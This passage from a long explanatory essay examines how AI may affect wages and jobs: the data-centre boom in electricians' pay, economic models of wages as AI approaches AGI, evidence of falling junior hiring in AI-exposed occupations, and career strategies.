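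These are good wages for a job that doesn't need a degree, but they don't show that electricians became scarcer over the long run. In May 2010 the median wage was $48,250, according to an archived edition of the bureau's *Electricians* page. It rose by 31% over the next fifteen years while consumer prices rose by about 47%, so the typical electrician's real pay fell by roughly a tenth. An influx of young workers may have pulled the median down.

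Pay for some skilled trades has risen faster than average in the states where companies are building the most data centres. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an analysis of federal data by the accounting firm KPMG. In the 12 states with the most data-centre construction, weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose by nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4% for all US industries. Nationally, pay rose 6.7% in the year to early 2026 at electrical contractors that work on offices, factories and data centres, and 2.6% at those that work on homes. KPMG found that this gap, measured as a yearly average, was the widest in figures going back to 2000.

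A worker whose pay rises 7% a year instead of 4% is about 6% ahead of other workers after two years. Stories from individual sites suggest much larger gains. An electrician in Abilene, Texas, said data centres paid at least three times as much as local contractors, and that one firm had lost 42 electricians in a day. The Chinese newspaper 金融时报 reports his account in *高薪抢工，美国数据中心建设告急* (2026) but cautions that the pay figure is his own estimate. IRMI's *Elevated construction and power generation equipment costs for AI data centers* says some skilled workers receive more than $200,000 a year, including signing bonuses.

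Longer hours may explain some of the KPMG gap in weekly pay. An electrician who works 60 hours a week and gets time and a half after 40 earns 75% more than in a 40-hour week. At the median hourly rate, that comes to about $106,000 over 50 weeks. Ken Simonson, chief economist of a US contractors' association, told Osmonbekov that data-centre developers offer overtime and also pay for travel, meals and housing.

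Employers are short of people, though. ConstructConnect cites an analysis of US job postings by the recruiter Randstad, which found that demand for electricians, welders and construction specialists rose by about 30% between 2022 and 2026. Postings for robotics technicians rose by 113%. Filling a skilled trade vacancy now takes 56 days on average, according to the same analysis. In a September survey by the US homebuilders' association, 47% of builders reported shortages, averaged across nine trades. That is more than at any time in the housing boom of 2004–06, even though builders are now starting far fewer homes.

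Articles about data centres often mention a shortage of 349,000 workers. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) explains that this figure comes from a contractors' group and covers all US construction. Most of those workers are needed to replace people who retire. Similarly, BLS forecasts 72,700 openings a year for electricians until 2035, but only about 7,600 of them would come from growth in the number of jobs. The other 90% would come from people leaving the trade.

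### What happens if the building stops?

IRMI estimates that a typical data centre employs 1,600 to 1,700 people during construction. Once it opens, it may need only a few dozen, according to AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*. Construction jobs therefore depend on how many data centres companies are building, not how many they have. For example, a company that builds two a year, each taking a year, would employ about 3,300 builders. If it stopped building once it had 20 and ran them all at full capacity, it would be using more AI than ever but employing no builders.

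Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of combined capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Their 2025 total was about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of this money buys chips. Simonson says developers treat labour costs as minor compared with what they expect to earn by opening sooner, which is why they can outbid homebuilders for electricians. This also means lower wages wouldn't save many jobs if developers lost confidence in those earnings.

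The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Share prices matter more to AI builders than they used to, because spending on the build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow (The Next Web, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, 2026). A company in that position needs savings or outside money to keep building. Peter Hanbury, a partner at the consulting firm Bain, thinks four separate things have to go right to justify the investment (Obando, *A $6 trillion question hangs over the AI construction boom*, 2026).

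The jobs figures don't show a slowdown yet. Osmonbekov reports that contractors that wire and fit out data centres, factories and offices added 80,600 jobs in the year to November, while those that work on homes lost 27,800. But most crews working in November were probably on projects that companies had approved well before shares fell, so these figures would be among the last to change.

The damage from a bust would depend on what share of electricians work on data centres, which official statistics don't count separately. If the share were 10%, halving data-centre construction would put about 41,000 electricians out of work, equal to nearly seven months of normal job openings. If the share were 20%, the losses would equal more than a year of openings. Homebuilders want workers, so many of these electricians would probably find another job, at homebuilders' pay. PwC's *The real risk to the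 AI economy* lists other customers for the same trades, such as power grids, chip factories and defence plants. PwC counts a backlog of announced US projects equal to nearly a decade of work for the current workforce, though companies can cancel projects they have only announced.

The last big construction bust substantially reduced electrician employment. US employers had 606,500 electricians on their payrolls in May 2005, according to *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*. In 2010 there were 577,000 electrician jobs, including the self-employed. If 7% were self-employed, as in 2025, about 537,000 were employees, more than a tenth fewer than in 2005. The two counts use different methods, so the true fall could be somewhat larger or smaller. The number of jobs has since grown to 821,000, but an apprentice who started in 2005 would have finished training in the middle of the slump.

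Power and permits could also change the number of jobs. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that utilities will grow faster than any other major sector between 2025 and 2035, partly because of AI, but will add only 58,800 jobs. Construction should add 410,700. Voters in several places backed new limits on data centres in the November midterm elections. Some analysts quoted by 金融时报 think developers will respond by hurrying to finish projects they have already started, which would raise demand for workers for a while. After that, fewer permits would reduce the number of sites.

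### Newcomers to the trades

High pay attracts people to the trades, and AI may push many office workers to look for other jobs. BLS expects the number of US office and administrative support jobs to fall by 4% by 2035. The trades are small by comparison. If one in every thousand US workers tried to become an electrician in the same year, about 170,000 people would compete for 72,700 openings.

They couldn't all compete for the best jobs right away, because the apprenticeship takes years and experienced electricians have to train them. About a fifth of US electricians are over 55, so many of those trainers will soon retire. But BLS notes that people with electrical experience from construction or the armed forces may qualify for a shorter apprenticeship. *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026) reports that the staffing company Kelly Services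 advises data-centre employers to recruit from telecoms and electricity-grid companies. Meta plans to spend $115 million on trades training this year, and Google has pledged $50 million. Both companies would like electricians to become easier to find and therefore cheaper to hire.

A shortage of workers doesn't always raise pay, even when no new workers enter the trade. KPMG studied US counties that lost construction workers to immigration enforcement between 2008 and 2013. Those counties built fewer homes, and the price of a comparable new home rose by 12% to 17% within three years, but construction wages didn't rise. One possible reason is that the trades on a building site depend on one another, as in the O-ring model, so electricians have less work when nobody is available to pour the foundations.

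### Predictable work goes first

Physical work varies a lot in how hard it is to automate. 80,000 Hours is much less confident about routine physical skills such as driving than about skilled work in unpredictable places. Driving takes place in public and changes constantly, but the driver makes only a few kinds of movement, and every trip produces data. Companies also don't need a humanoid to do it. They can put sensors and software in a vehicle that a factory already makes in large numbers, so the reducer shortage and most of the billion-robot arithmetic don't apply. (Long-haul trucking is especially exposed because the job has so few other tasks.)

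BLS nevertheless projects 4.3% more jobs in transport and moving materials by 2035, slightly faster growth than for US jobs as a whole. The group includes warehouse staff as well as drivers, and online shopping creates more work for both. Even if the forecast is right for the group, it could be wrong for taxi drivers, whose jobs depend on how fast companies like Waymo expand.

Construction has predictable parts too. A builder who needs 400 identical electrical panels can have a factory assemble them, and a robot that does one task at one station is already useful there. The electrician on site would then connect the finished panels and deal with whatever doesn't fit. This is the focus effect again, and it could raise her pay while the number of electricians per data centre falls. Factories help a plumber in an old house less, because she often doesn't know which part she needs until she has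 opened the wall.

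## What happens to wages if AI can do every task?

An electrician who connects factory-made panels can earn more because machines have taken over the rest of the work. Several economists have applied this idea to a whole economy and asked what happens once machines can do the electrician's part too. They usually call this point *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can. Most of their models predict that pay for the remaining human work will rise as AI approaches that point, but the models differ on how long the rise lasts and what follows it.

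### Slow growth and well-paid weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) has the most cautious of these models. In it, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once they are cheaper. How much a shortage of one task limits output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of the other tasks can make up for it. The model sets this at 0.3. At any value below one, every task is essential, so if one task is limited, output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of all the others.

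Suppose AI makes the tasks behind a share s of GDP free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. If the elasticity is σ (sigma), GDP is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at a third of GDP, and making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by about 19%. Jones's later journal article gives the same 19% for AI that replaces half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The formula gives 19% for half of all inputs at an elasticity of 0.2, so the later article seems to assume tighter bottlenecks.

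The history of computing makes such small numbers less surprising. A desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

Scarce tasks also pay well. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that these weak links "earn high returns". Suppose every insurance claim needs one AI assessment and one human decision. Once assessments are plentiful, an extra decision is worth as much as a settled claim because it allows one more claim to be settled, while an extra assessment is worth nothing. But Jones expects Uber drivers' wages to fall, because AI can do their whole job.

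Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving as they have across private business since 1950. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Like past business | Like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in getting better at a task | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
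| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the very long run, the *labour share*, the part of national income paid to workers, depends on whether any essential tasks still need people. If machines end up doing everything, the labour share falls to zero. If even 3% of tasks always need people, it rises to 100%, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the slower simulation, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so people couldn't use growth figures from that period to predict which outcome will follow.

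The historical estimates are shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If automation went half as fast as its answers imply, their minimum estimate of machines' lead over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Other critics accept the history but doubt that AI will repeat it. The blog Bayesian Investor objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have much effect on them. In the newest version of Jones's fast simulation, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because it predicts that robots will be able to do general labour by about 2030. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks alike, whereas real companies would aim their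 research at whichever bottleneck cost them most. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the population, and AI that improves itself.

These are good objections to the dates. AI went from hour-long software tasks to week-long ones in about a year and a half, which nobody would have predicted from seventy years of gradual automation. The objections are weaker against the claim about pay. If Coey is right, high pay at a bottleneck draws researchers to it, so pay there would rise, but only briefly.

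### Why every growth bottleneck gets automated

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo looks at the end of the process, making two assumptions. The first is that AI can do any task if it has enough *compute*, the computing capacity to run it. This includes physical work, which AI does by controlling machines. The second is that the world's compute keeps growing without limit.

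The amount of any task that gets done is then:

hours of human work + compute used ÷ α

Here α (alpha) is the compute that AI needs to do what a person does in an hour.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. A *growth bottleneck* must expand, or become ever more expensive, for the economy to keep growing. Possible examples include energy production, housing, science and logistics. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed in quantity while the economy grows. He suggests hospitality, crafts, design, customer support and the work of judges as examples.

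Suppose that one growth bottleneck is work that only people do. The number of people is fixed while compute keeps growing, so the price of their work rises without limit. But AI could do the same work for a fixed amount of compute, so it eventually becomes cheaper and firms switch to it. AI therefore ends up doing all bottleneck work, but people may keep doing some supplementary work, because its price may never rise enough to justify the compute.

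A made-up economy with two tasks shows how this affects wages. Its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of work done on the two tasks. Each unit of compute does one unit of the first task, and 100 people each do one unit of the second. While AI can't do the second task, output is √(compute × 100), of which half goes to the people and half goes to compute.

Then AI learns the second task, but needs four units of compute to do what one person does. The hundred people are now equivalent to 400 units of compute. Output is highest when half of the combined total goes to each task, which gives:

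(compute + 400) ÷ 4

| Compute | Output if only people can do the second task | Wage | Output if AI can do it too | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 2 | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 250,100 | 1 | 0.04% |

(Below 400 units, compute is too scarce to spend on the second task, so AI's ability to do it makes no difference.)

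Before AI learned the second task, output depended on compute multiplied by labour, so more compute raised every wage. Afterwards, output depends on the sum of the two, so extra compute no longer makes a worker more valuable. She does the work of four units of compute, which is worth one unit of output whether the economy has 1,600 units of compute or a million. If she asked for a wage of 2, the firm would rent four units of compute for 1 instead.

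Restrepo shows that this holds however tasks are combined, as long as doubling all the inputs doubles output. The limit also applies to supplementary work. People who do it earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because otherwise firms would buy the compute.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't prevent this

Under David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively best. The same logic seems to imply that people will always have something to sell to what Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a data center".

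People still have something to sell, and Restrepo's workers keep their jobs and their pay, but under the theory there may be no task that only people do. With 10,000 units of compute, the economy in the table needs 1,300 units of the second task, and its hundred people can supply only 100. AI supplies the other 1,200, so its cost sets the price for everybody. Similarly, a small country can specialise in a good, but if a much larger trading partner also makes it, the larger country's costs set the price.

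### Higher wages and a vanishing share

Wages can be higher than before even if labour's share of income is near zero, because the rest of the economy has grown so much. Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. If firms outside the zone paid them less than that in total, they could do better by leaving, so competition keeps total wages at least that high.

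The argument has gaps, and Restrepo acknowledges one of them. Workers in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for the land, energy and minerals they need. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that scarcity of such resources can lead to stagnation and a collapse in wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of such a wage collapse at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, though it adds that people could still live well on dividends or government support.

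Whether workers gain from AGI also depends on the starting point. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, but today's workers already benefit from computers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this criticism in *Discussion*, an official commentary on his paper, and think it is unclear whether workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. In the table, if AI learned the second task when the economy already had 10,000 units of compute, the wage would fall from 5 to 1, even as output more than doubled. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

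Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10^25. If computers performed 10^28, people would supply about 0.8% of the total, which is also the most the labour share could be. At the higher figure, the maximum would be 44%, and compute would have to grow another hundredfold to bring it down to 0.8%.

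Restrepo's paper estimates existing compute at about 10^21 operations a second, so reaching 10^28 would take some 23 doublings. But AI may not need a brain's worth of compute to do a person's job. The paper's 10^21 operations a second match the compute of only 100,000 brains, while Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million advanced AI agents at once. The two estimates are several years apart, and an agent can't yet do everything a person can. Still, if an agent needed a hundredth of a brain's compute, the limit on the labour share would fall from 0.8% to about 0.008%.

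The actual labour share is nowhere near this. US employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). If the share stays below half, 2026 will be the first such year since records began in 1929. Jones and Tonetti's figure of around two-thirds is higher, probably because broader measures also count some of what self-employed people earn. Restrepo would expect a record low, but a fall of this size could easily have other causes.

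### A tenfold rise, then a crash

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model in which investment in compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more compute. 80,000 Hours describes a run in which AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. In that run, wages rise about tenfold until around 2037 and then crash to zero. The crash comes years after AI can do every task because the world first has to build enough compute to do them all.

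The size of the rise shouldn't be taken literally, since wages would have to grow by about 23% a year to increase tenfold between 2026 and 2037. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) say GATE's default settings predict economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They also say these settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. GATE also assumes that AI can replace manual workers without robots, so it probably predicts the crash in their wages too early.

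Growth is faster in GATE than in Jones and Tonetti's model partly because GATE's bottlenecks are weaker. Its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. With that value in the earlier formula, free cognitive labour would add 87% to GDP instead of 19%. Potlogea and Ho tried adding assumptions that slow growth, including one that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks.

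Whether wages crash depends on whether some tasks always need people and on who can do them. Suppose workers are spread evenly across all tasks, the elasticity is 0.3, and AI makes 99% of the tasks free and unlimited while the last 1% always needs people. If only the workers already doing that 1% can do it, output rises about sevenfold and they receive all of it, about 720 times the old average wage each, while everyone else's work is worth nothing. If everyone can learn the last task, output rises about 720-fold and everyone earns about 720 times the old average wage. These are theoretical limits, not forecasts.

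In Korinek and Suh's model, what happens to wages depends on how complex human tasks can get. The brain's capacity is finite, so perhaps a large enough computer could do every task, and wages would collapse once AI could do them all. If some tasks are always too complex for AI, and there are enough of them, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh also simulate an intermediate case, in which a burst of office automation leaves many harder tasks untouched. Wages collapse at first, because too many people compete for the remaining work, and recover once investment in machines catches up. They also find that workers with different skills could split into a shrinking group of superstars and a majority whose work is worth little.

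A long tail of human tasks isn't enough to keep wages rising, however. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns each task from the data firms produce by doing it. The share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly. If it halved between year 10 and year 20, for example, it might take until year 40 to halve again. Even so, wages rise at first and then stagnate. The tasks AI is bad at are bottlenecks in production. Tighter bottlenecks would raise wages if technology were fixed, but in this model they lead firms to do more of those tasks, which generates the data AI needs to learn them.

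### Work that people want from a person

Imas thinks that as AI makes most things cheap, people will spend more of their money on services they value partly because a person provides them, such as care, art and luxury hospitality. These relational jobs could then grow even if AI were able to do them. The first step of his argument, the shift in spending, has good support. Thompson and colleagues point to ample evidence that people spend a larger share of their income on things like healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer.

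Imas's experiments with the economist Kristóf Madarász also suggest why human work might keep its value. People were willing to pay more for a good when others were barred from buying it, and bidders in an auction offered more when the experimenters randomly excluded some of their rivals. A human singer's performance is exclusive because she can be in only one room at a time, while AI can sing to everyone at once. But the experiments show that people value exclusivity, not that they insist on a human, and a company could make an AI performance exclusive by limiting the number of tickets.

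Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, is available at any hour and never gets tired. He asks whether the patient would still insist on a person, and whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human. If not, the human touch only raises the amount of compute needed to replace the worker. She may keep her job because replacing her is expensive, but the cost of that compute still limits her wage.

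This is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but much less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues argue that no amount of compute can replace an athlete, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. If people always spent 20% of their income on such services and all the money went to the performers, the labour share could never fall below 20%.

It is unclear how much spending is like sport and how much is like medicine. Some couples settle for recorded music at their wedding, which suggests that many people like a human touch but won't pay much for it. Society could also choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. The two economists in Empiricrafting's discussion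 of Restrepo's paper expect labour's share of income to fall a long way but probably stay above zero for centuries. One of them gives a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

### How long does a bottleneck pay?

Restrepo describes two ways for a bottleneck to end. If AI can already do the work but compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. In the table, the wage climbs to 1 and stays there. If compute is plentiful but nobody has found a method for doing the work, the wage keeps climbing until somebody finds one and then drops at once. With 10,000 units of compute, it falls from 5 to 1. If compute doubles every year and the discovery comes two years later, it falls from 10 to 1. According to Fortune (2026), the current moment looks more like this second kind of transition, and the skilled trades show a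 resemblance to it.

At the current pace, a task won't remain a bottleneck for long just because AI is too expensive to do it. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an AI that costs a thousand times as much as a worker for the same job would match the worker's cost in less than three years. If the cost only halved each year, it would take ten.

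Thompson and colleagues expect costs to be a more lasting obstacle. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that yearly gains in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–13. Their warning is still relevant to jobs where compute is a small part of the cost of automation. But one of their main examples is out of date. They described ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, as a case where vast amounts of extra compute brought little improvement, because the best AI scored 16% and the average person 62%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

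The remaining question is whether AI will be able to do every task. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is their own estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so these dates could easily be wrong by years.

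Even if the forecast is right, compute would limit AI for a while. Agents can work 168 hours a week, so at a person's speed, the 33 to 171 million agents in Epoch AI's estimate could do the work of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers. That would cover a large part of the world's office work, but not all work. As with robots, the best-paid bottlenecks that AI can handle would probably be among the first it automates. Automating manual bottlenecks would also have to wait for robots.

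The models can't predict how many years any particular skill has left, because they take the date at which AI learns each task as given or extrapolate it from the past. But they suggest that someone already working in a bottleneck can earn a lot even if it is short-lived. In the example, three years at a wage of 5 pay as much as fifteen years at a wage of 1.

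## Who can get into the scarce jobs, and how should a career be planned around them?

A few years in a scarce, well-paid job can be worth more than a long career elsewhere, but only to people who can get in. Reviewing, directing and deploying AI usually require experience. If the insurer's AI settles small water-damage claims, somebody has to notice when a settlement is wrong. Today's claims managers learned to do that by handling small claims themselves, and beginners won't get that practice if the AI handles all the small claims. In the mammography experiment, when the AI was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right less than half as often as the most experienced. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want experienced reviewers, even though they now have less need to employ the beginners who would gain that experience.

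### How juniors used to pay for their training

A junior employee does routine work cheaply and learns from senior colleagues in return. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year. Her document reviews are worth $75,000 to the firm, and the time partners spend teaching her costs $15,000, so the firm breaks even. If AI can do the same reviews for $5,000, hers are worth only $5,000 too. To break even, the firm would have to charge her $10,000 a year instead of paying her.

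According to Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy*, which describes a July talk by Garicano, Garicano thinks universities will have to take over training that used to happen at work, or graduates will end up paying for internships.

Few graduates could afford to pay for their training, and banks are reluctant to lend for it because they can't repossess what a trainee has learned. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, includes this problem in a model of economic growth. Novices pick up *tacit* knowledge, which nobody can write down, by working beside an expert. Automating entry-level tasks raises output at once. But if the best experts then take on fewer novices, more people learn from worse experts and later become worse teachers, so growth slows. This can happen even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. The effect reverses if AI saves the best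 experts so much supervision time that they expand and train more people. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the case of slower growth better, though that evidence doesn't track where the affected juniors go.

### Are junior jobs disappearing?

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, the largest US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI, and measures employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

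By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and risen about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages still grew by about 4% in the most exposed group.

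Firms hired fewer young people into these jobs but didn't dismiss more of them. The declines are largest in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI instead of working through them with it, judging by records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Base pay has hardly changed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures monthly, reported in October that employment in the most exposed group had fallen over the past year by 5.4% among women aged 22 to 25 and 3.1% among men of that age.

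*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations, using the online résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an AI adopter if the firm has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up under 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

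Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms. It then fell by about 9% relative to the others within six quarters, while senior employment kept to its earlier trend. Slower hiring again explains most of the fall. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in the adopters' adverts for junior jobs. So the firms that advertised for adoption workers were also the ones that cut back on beginners. (Employers are changing junior jobs as well as cutting them. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) finds that they have both shifted junior hiring between kinds of job and rewritten what the jobs involve.)

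Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, when AI was far weaker than it is now, which is odd if AI caused the decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms expected too much of AI, some of the jobs could come back. Or something besides AI may have started the decline.

### What else could explain it

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, find that junior job adverts fell further than senior ones in occupations exposed to AI. But the gap opened in 2021–22, its trend didn't change when ChatGPT came out, and it disappears once they account for how easily people can do each job remotely.

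Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations on their own data. Young people's employment fell 18 percentage points further in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. That gap is unchanged after accounting for interest rates, falls to 15 points after accounting for remote work, and halves to 9 after accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation. The last result is hard to interpret, because graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling, or AI may be best at replacing what universities teach.

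During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by 30 points, so the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier rise. But that reversal was complete by November 2022, and the decline has continued for more than three years since.

A bigger worry is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists add that their estimates accounting for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

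Unemployment figures don't show a crisis either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment rate didn't jump compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change that conclusion.

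These results can be consistent, because a graduate who wanted to be a data analyst but works in a shop isn't counted as unemployed. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Irene Chang, who graduated in engineering from Georgia Tech in May, said she had sent about 450 applications, mainly for data analyst jobs, and had 19 interviews but no offers. If she takes other work instead, she will no longer count as unemployed, but she will be less likely to ever supervise an AI analyst.

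Results from other countries differ too. A Swedish study that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite found a 5.5% relative fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

The think tank Brookings concludes from studies like these that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. Measures of AI exposure disagree, and exposed occupations also differ from others in pandemic over-hiring and remote work. Company statements are also unreliable, since a chief executive would rather blame AI for a hiring freeze than admit to having hired too many people. But Brookings was reviewing the 2025 version of the ADP study, and the gap has grown since, long after interest rates peaked. It seems likely that firms are hiring fewer beginners into exposed jobs, partly because of AI,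 but the national data suggest that the 19% figure is too high for the whole country.

### When automating junior work lowers output

Losing junior jobs could make the whole economy poorer, not just the juniors. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models people who work for two periods. They can take a job that needs no experience or start as juniors in a career where only former juniors can do the senior work. Machines can do the junior tasks but not the senior ones.

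Suppose juniors earn 100 and seniors 200, and young people value a unit of later pay at 0.8 of a unit now. With the model's production formula and a fixed interest rate, cheaper machines change pay as follows:

| Saving from using machines for junior tasks | Junior pay | Senior pay | Total over a career | What the career is worth to a young person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 300 | 260 |
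| 5% | 95 | 205 | 300 | 259 |
| 25% | 75 | 231 | 306 | 260 |
| 50% | 50 | 283 | 333 | 276 |

When machines are 5% cheaper, junior pay falls to match the machines' cost, and senior pay rises by about as much because seniors have cheaper help. Total pay over a career hardly changes, but more of it comes late, so some young people choose the other job, even though they would have produced more over their lives in the career that needs experience. Output rises at first, while the existing seniors are still working, and then settles below its old level. If the saving is large enough, the direct gain from cheaper junior work outweighs this loss and output ends up higher.

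People who are already senior do best, because they get the higher senior pay without having worked for the lower junior pay. Asriyan and colleagues find some support for the model in the spread of robots through US industries. Where robots mostly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce got older, and pay rose more steeply with age.

AI's savings in programming look much too large for this trap to apply, judging by the Bun and GitHub rewrites. Small savings are more likely where a person still has to check nearly everything. The ADP data also don't match the model very well, since junior pay has held steady while hiring has fallen. That may be worse for beginners, who can't get hired even if they would accept lower pay.

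### Three strategies and what they assume

Todd advises people to "ride the wave" by moving to whichever skills are most valuable at the time, instead of looking for a permanently safe job. This favours skills that pay well for the time they take to learn and are useful to many employers. 80,000 Hours therefore considers eight years of medical school much riskier than it used to be, and warns that an expert in early Roman portraiture has few other options. Todd assumes that people can spot the next scarce skill early and find someone to hire them without a track record in it. People who learned only prompt writing in 2023 spotted a skill early, but it didn't stay scarce long enough to help them.

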